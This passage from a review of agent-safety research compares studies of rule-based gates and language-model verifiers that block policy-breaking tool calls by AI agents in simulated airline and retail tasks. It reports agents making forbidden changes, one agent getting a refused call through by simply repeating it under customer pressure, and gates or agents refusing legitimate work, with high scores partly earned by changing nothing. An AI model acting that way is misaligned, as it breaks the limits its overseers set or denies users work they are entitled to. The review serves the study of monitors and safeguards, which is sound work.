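| 24 where no gate did | 0.48 | 56 of 120 | 62 of 120 | 5.0 |

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 12.4

The 5-point gain in the second row could easily be chance, since gates that never block anything can't change a run. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts with gates, compared with 8% without them.

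The same team ran the replication on the same 50 tasks, so it rules out lucky seeds as an explanation, but the gates may still happen to suit those tasks. The result is also a task success rate, and Reddy and colleagues did not count how many runs reached the right state after breaking a rule that no gate covered.

Each block was judged by whether the benchmark's reference solution made the same call. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, a precision of 5%. The baggage gate therefore mostly stopped legitimate work, and nobody would have noticed this from the overall score.

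Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. In a five-gate version, however, removing that gate lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. These differences are reported without error margins, so it is hard to know how much each gate contributed.

Calls went ahead if a gate crashed. This keeps faulty gates from lowering the success rate, but a crash in the cancellation gate would let through the call it is meant to block.

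A control experiment added gates to eight retail tasks whose tools already enforced their own rules. Successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference that chance could explain. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected retries.

The evidence that the gates improve task success is weaker for GPT-5.2, a stronger model. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has replicated the result. On three tasks, the gates blocked calls and the model did worse than it did without the gates.

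### A test that measured safe success

Yu and colleagues measured safe task completion directly. In their system, a language model turns a written policy into rules, ordinary software discards the defective ones, and a fixed gate enforces the rest. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so their scores are more informative than those of Agent-C and Soteria, which used the same rules for monitoring and scoring.

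| Agent and tasks | Task success: no gate / gate | Safe success: no gate / gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, airline | 39.2% / 47.6% | 32.4% / 47.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, airline | 22.8% / 46.8% | 18.4% / 46.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B, retail | 52.4% / 50.2% | 41.0% / 47.8% |

The retail gain depends on how one reads the policy. Yu and colleagues required a separate "yes" from the customer for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, safe success is already 47.1% without the gate, and the gain nearly disappears. The airline gains hold under both readings.

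Another explanation for the airline results is that the gate made Llama change the database less often, and changing nothing is often correct. This is the correct outcome in 20 to 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, depending on the version. Llama made 413 changes without the gate and 28 with it, over 250 runs each. Its 46.8% score is about what an agent could get by politely refusing every request. On retail tasks, the agent with a gate made almost as many changes as before (582 compared with 611), and task success did not rise.

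Gates seem to raise task success mainly on tasks where the agent should change nothing. These gains are useful, since a wrongly cancelled reservation is a real loss. But they are much weaker evidence that an agent blocked while attempting a permitted change will find the permitted way to make it.

### Why the results differ

How well a language-model verifier works seems to depend on the model. Yu and colleagues also tested one, which read the whole conversation before each change. With a capable model, it did about as well as the fixed gate on airline tasks, though runs took 74% longer. With a smaller local model, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts fell to 16%, compared with 32% for the fixed gate. Models of 9 and 20 billion parameters checking their own work are probably among the weakest such verifiers.

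A verifier also needs the right facts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested gates in 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench. The gates checked the evidence before a change, returned a rejected change to the agent for correction, or handed the case to a human. Agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes without gates, and the gates did not significantly reduce that rate. Reddy and colleagues' functions read the database directly, but these gates worked from a summary that omitted the order's status and whether the customer had authenticated, so they rejected valid requests.

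How much a gate helps depends on how often the agent makes the mistakes it covers. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, put the same kind of rule-based gate in front of two agents on the airline tasks. Qwen3-235B improved from 39% to 54%, while Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, went from 73% to 75.5%, a change within the margin of error. Without a gate, Qwen3-235B broke one of the rules in 24% of its runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 3.5%. The smaller model's remaining mistakes were mostly wrong details in permitted calls, such as the wrong flight or payment method, which eligibility rules can't detect.

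The tools matter for the same reason. When they enforce their own rules, as in the retail control, few unsafe steps are left for a gate to block.

Agents also do better when the refusal includes help. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks with a required safeguard, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made the safeguard's usual tool fail three times. One version of the gate only blocked the unprotected step. The other also told the agent which conditions were still unmet and guided it towards a valid alternative. Every version gave the agent the same tools.

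| Agent | Completed with the safeguard: block only | Block plus guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 | 21 of 33 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 | 35 of 35 |

Neither version let an unprotected step through in any run. The improvement is statistically clear for DeepSeek Flash and borderline for GPT-4o mini. A third agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did nearly perfectly with blocking alone, which left little for the guidance to improve. Ma and colleagues also show that task success can be misleading. With no gate, Qwen Plus finished 30 of 36 tasks, but the safeguard was in place for only 7 of those it finished.

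In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested which part of such messages is useful. When a tool returns a bad result, their monitor sends the agent a description of the fault and a list of tools that could help, without blocking anything. This raised completion on one benchmark from 10.9% to 28.1%. Removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, while the amount of detail about the fault made no measurable difference.

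Part of the gain from Reddy and colleagues' gates may therefore come from the reasons returned with each rejection, as they acknowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, showing Qwen3-235B which rules applied to a reservation, without blocking anything, raised success from 39% to 52%, almost as much as their gate did. But the agent still made 4 forbidden changes in 100 runs, compared with 26 with no help and none with the gate. In another version, the software refused a forbidden call once but allowed it if the agent repeated it. The agent made 8 forbidden changes this way, typically under pressure from the simulated customer.

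A good refusal includes the rule, the missing condition and a tool that could satisfy that condition. If no permitted route exists, the agent can hand the case to a person, though someone who approves by habit won't add much protection.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. Soteria improved safe success for Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than those in *The Verifier Tax*, but it combined planning with a monitor.

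*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests newer models on office tasks and scores them separately on handling suspicious requests safely and completing work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96% on safety and 93% on completion, while GPT-6 Astra scored about 99% and 84%. With models like these, a gate has fewer unsafe actions to block, and it can't make an agent finish legitimate work that the agent wrongly declines. The remaining violations may still justify a gate where one mistake would be very harmful, but task success seems unlikely to rise as much as it did for GPT-4o mini.

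### How the survey grades the evidence

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for judging how far to trust a body of evidence. Seven get the lowest rating, "very low", which means larger studies would probably find substantially different figures. The seven include claims about the verifier tax, the perfect rule compliance of systems such as Agent-C, and the low accuracy of translations into a planning language.

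The survey rates the other two claims "moderate". One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark. The other is that models write syntactically valid logical formulas more than 90% of the time. Even these ratings are generous, because the survey starts every claim at "high", while GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low".

The verifier tax claim lost three levels because it comes from a single study in a narrow domain, with no confidence intervals for its main figures. The survey also words the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), which Sah and colleagues' results don't support. In all eight comparisons with the unguarded agent, the safe success rate with a verifier was the same or slightly higher.

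The survey did not grade the tests of fixed gates by Reddy, Yu, Zhang and their colleagues, which came out after its systematic search ended in May 2026. The three separate groups found gains with different agents and different rules, which answers the objection about relying on a single study, but all three found the gains in the same simulated airline.
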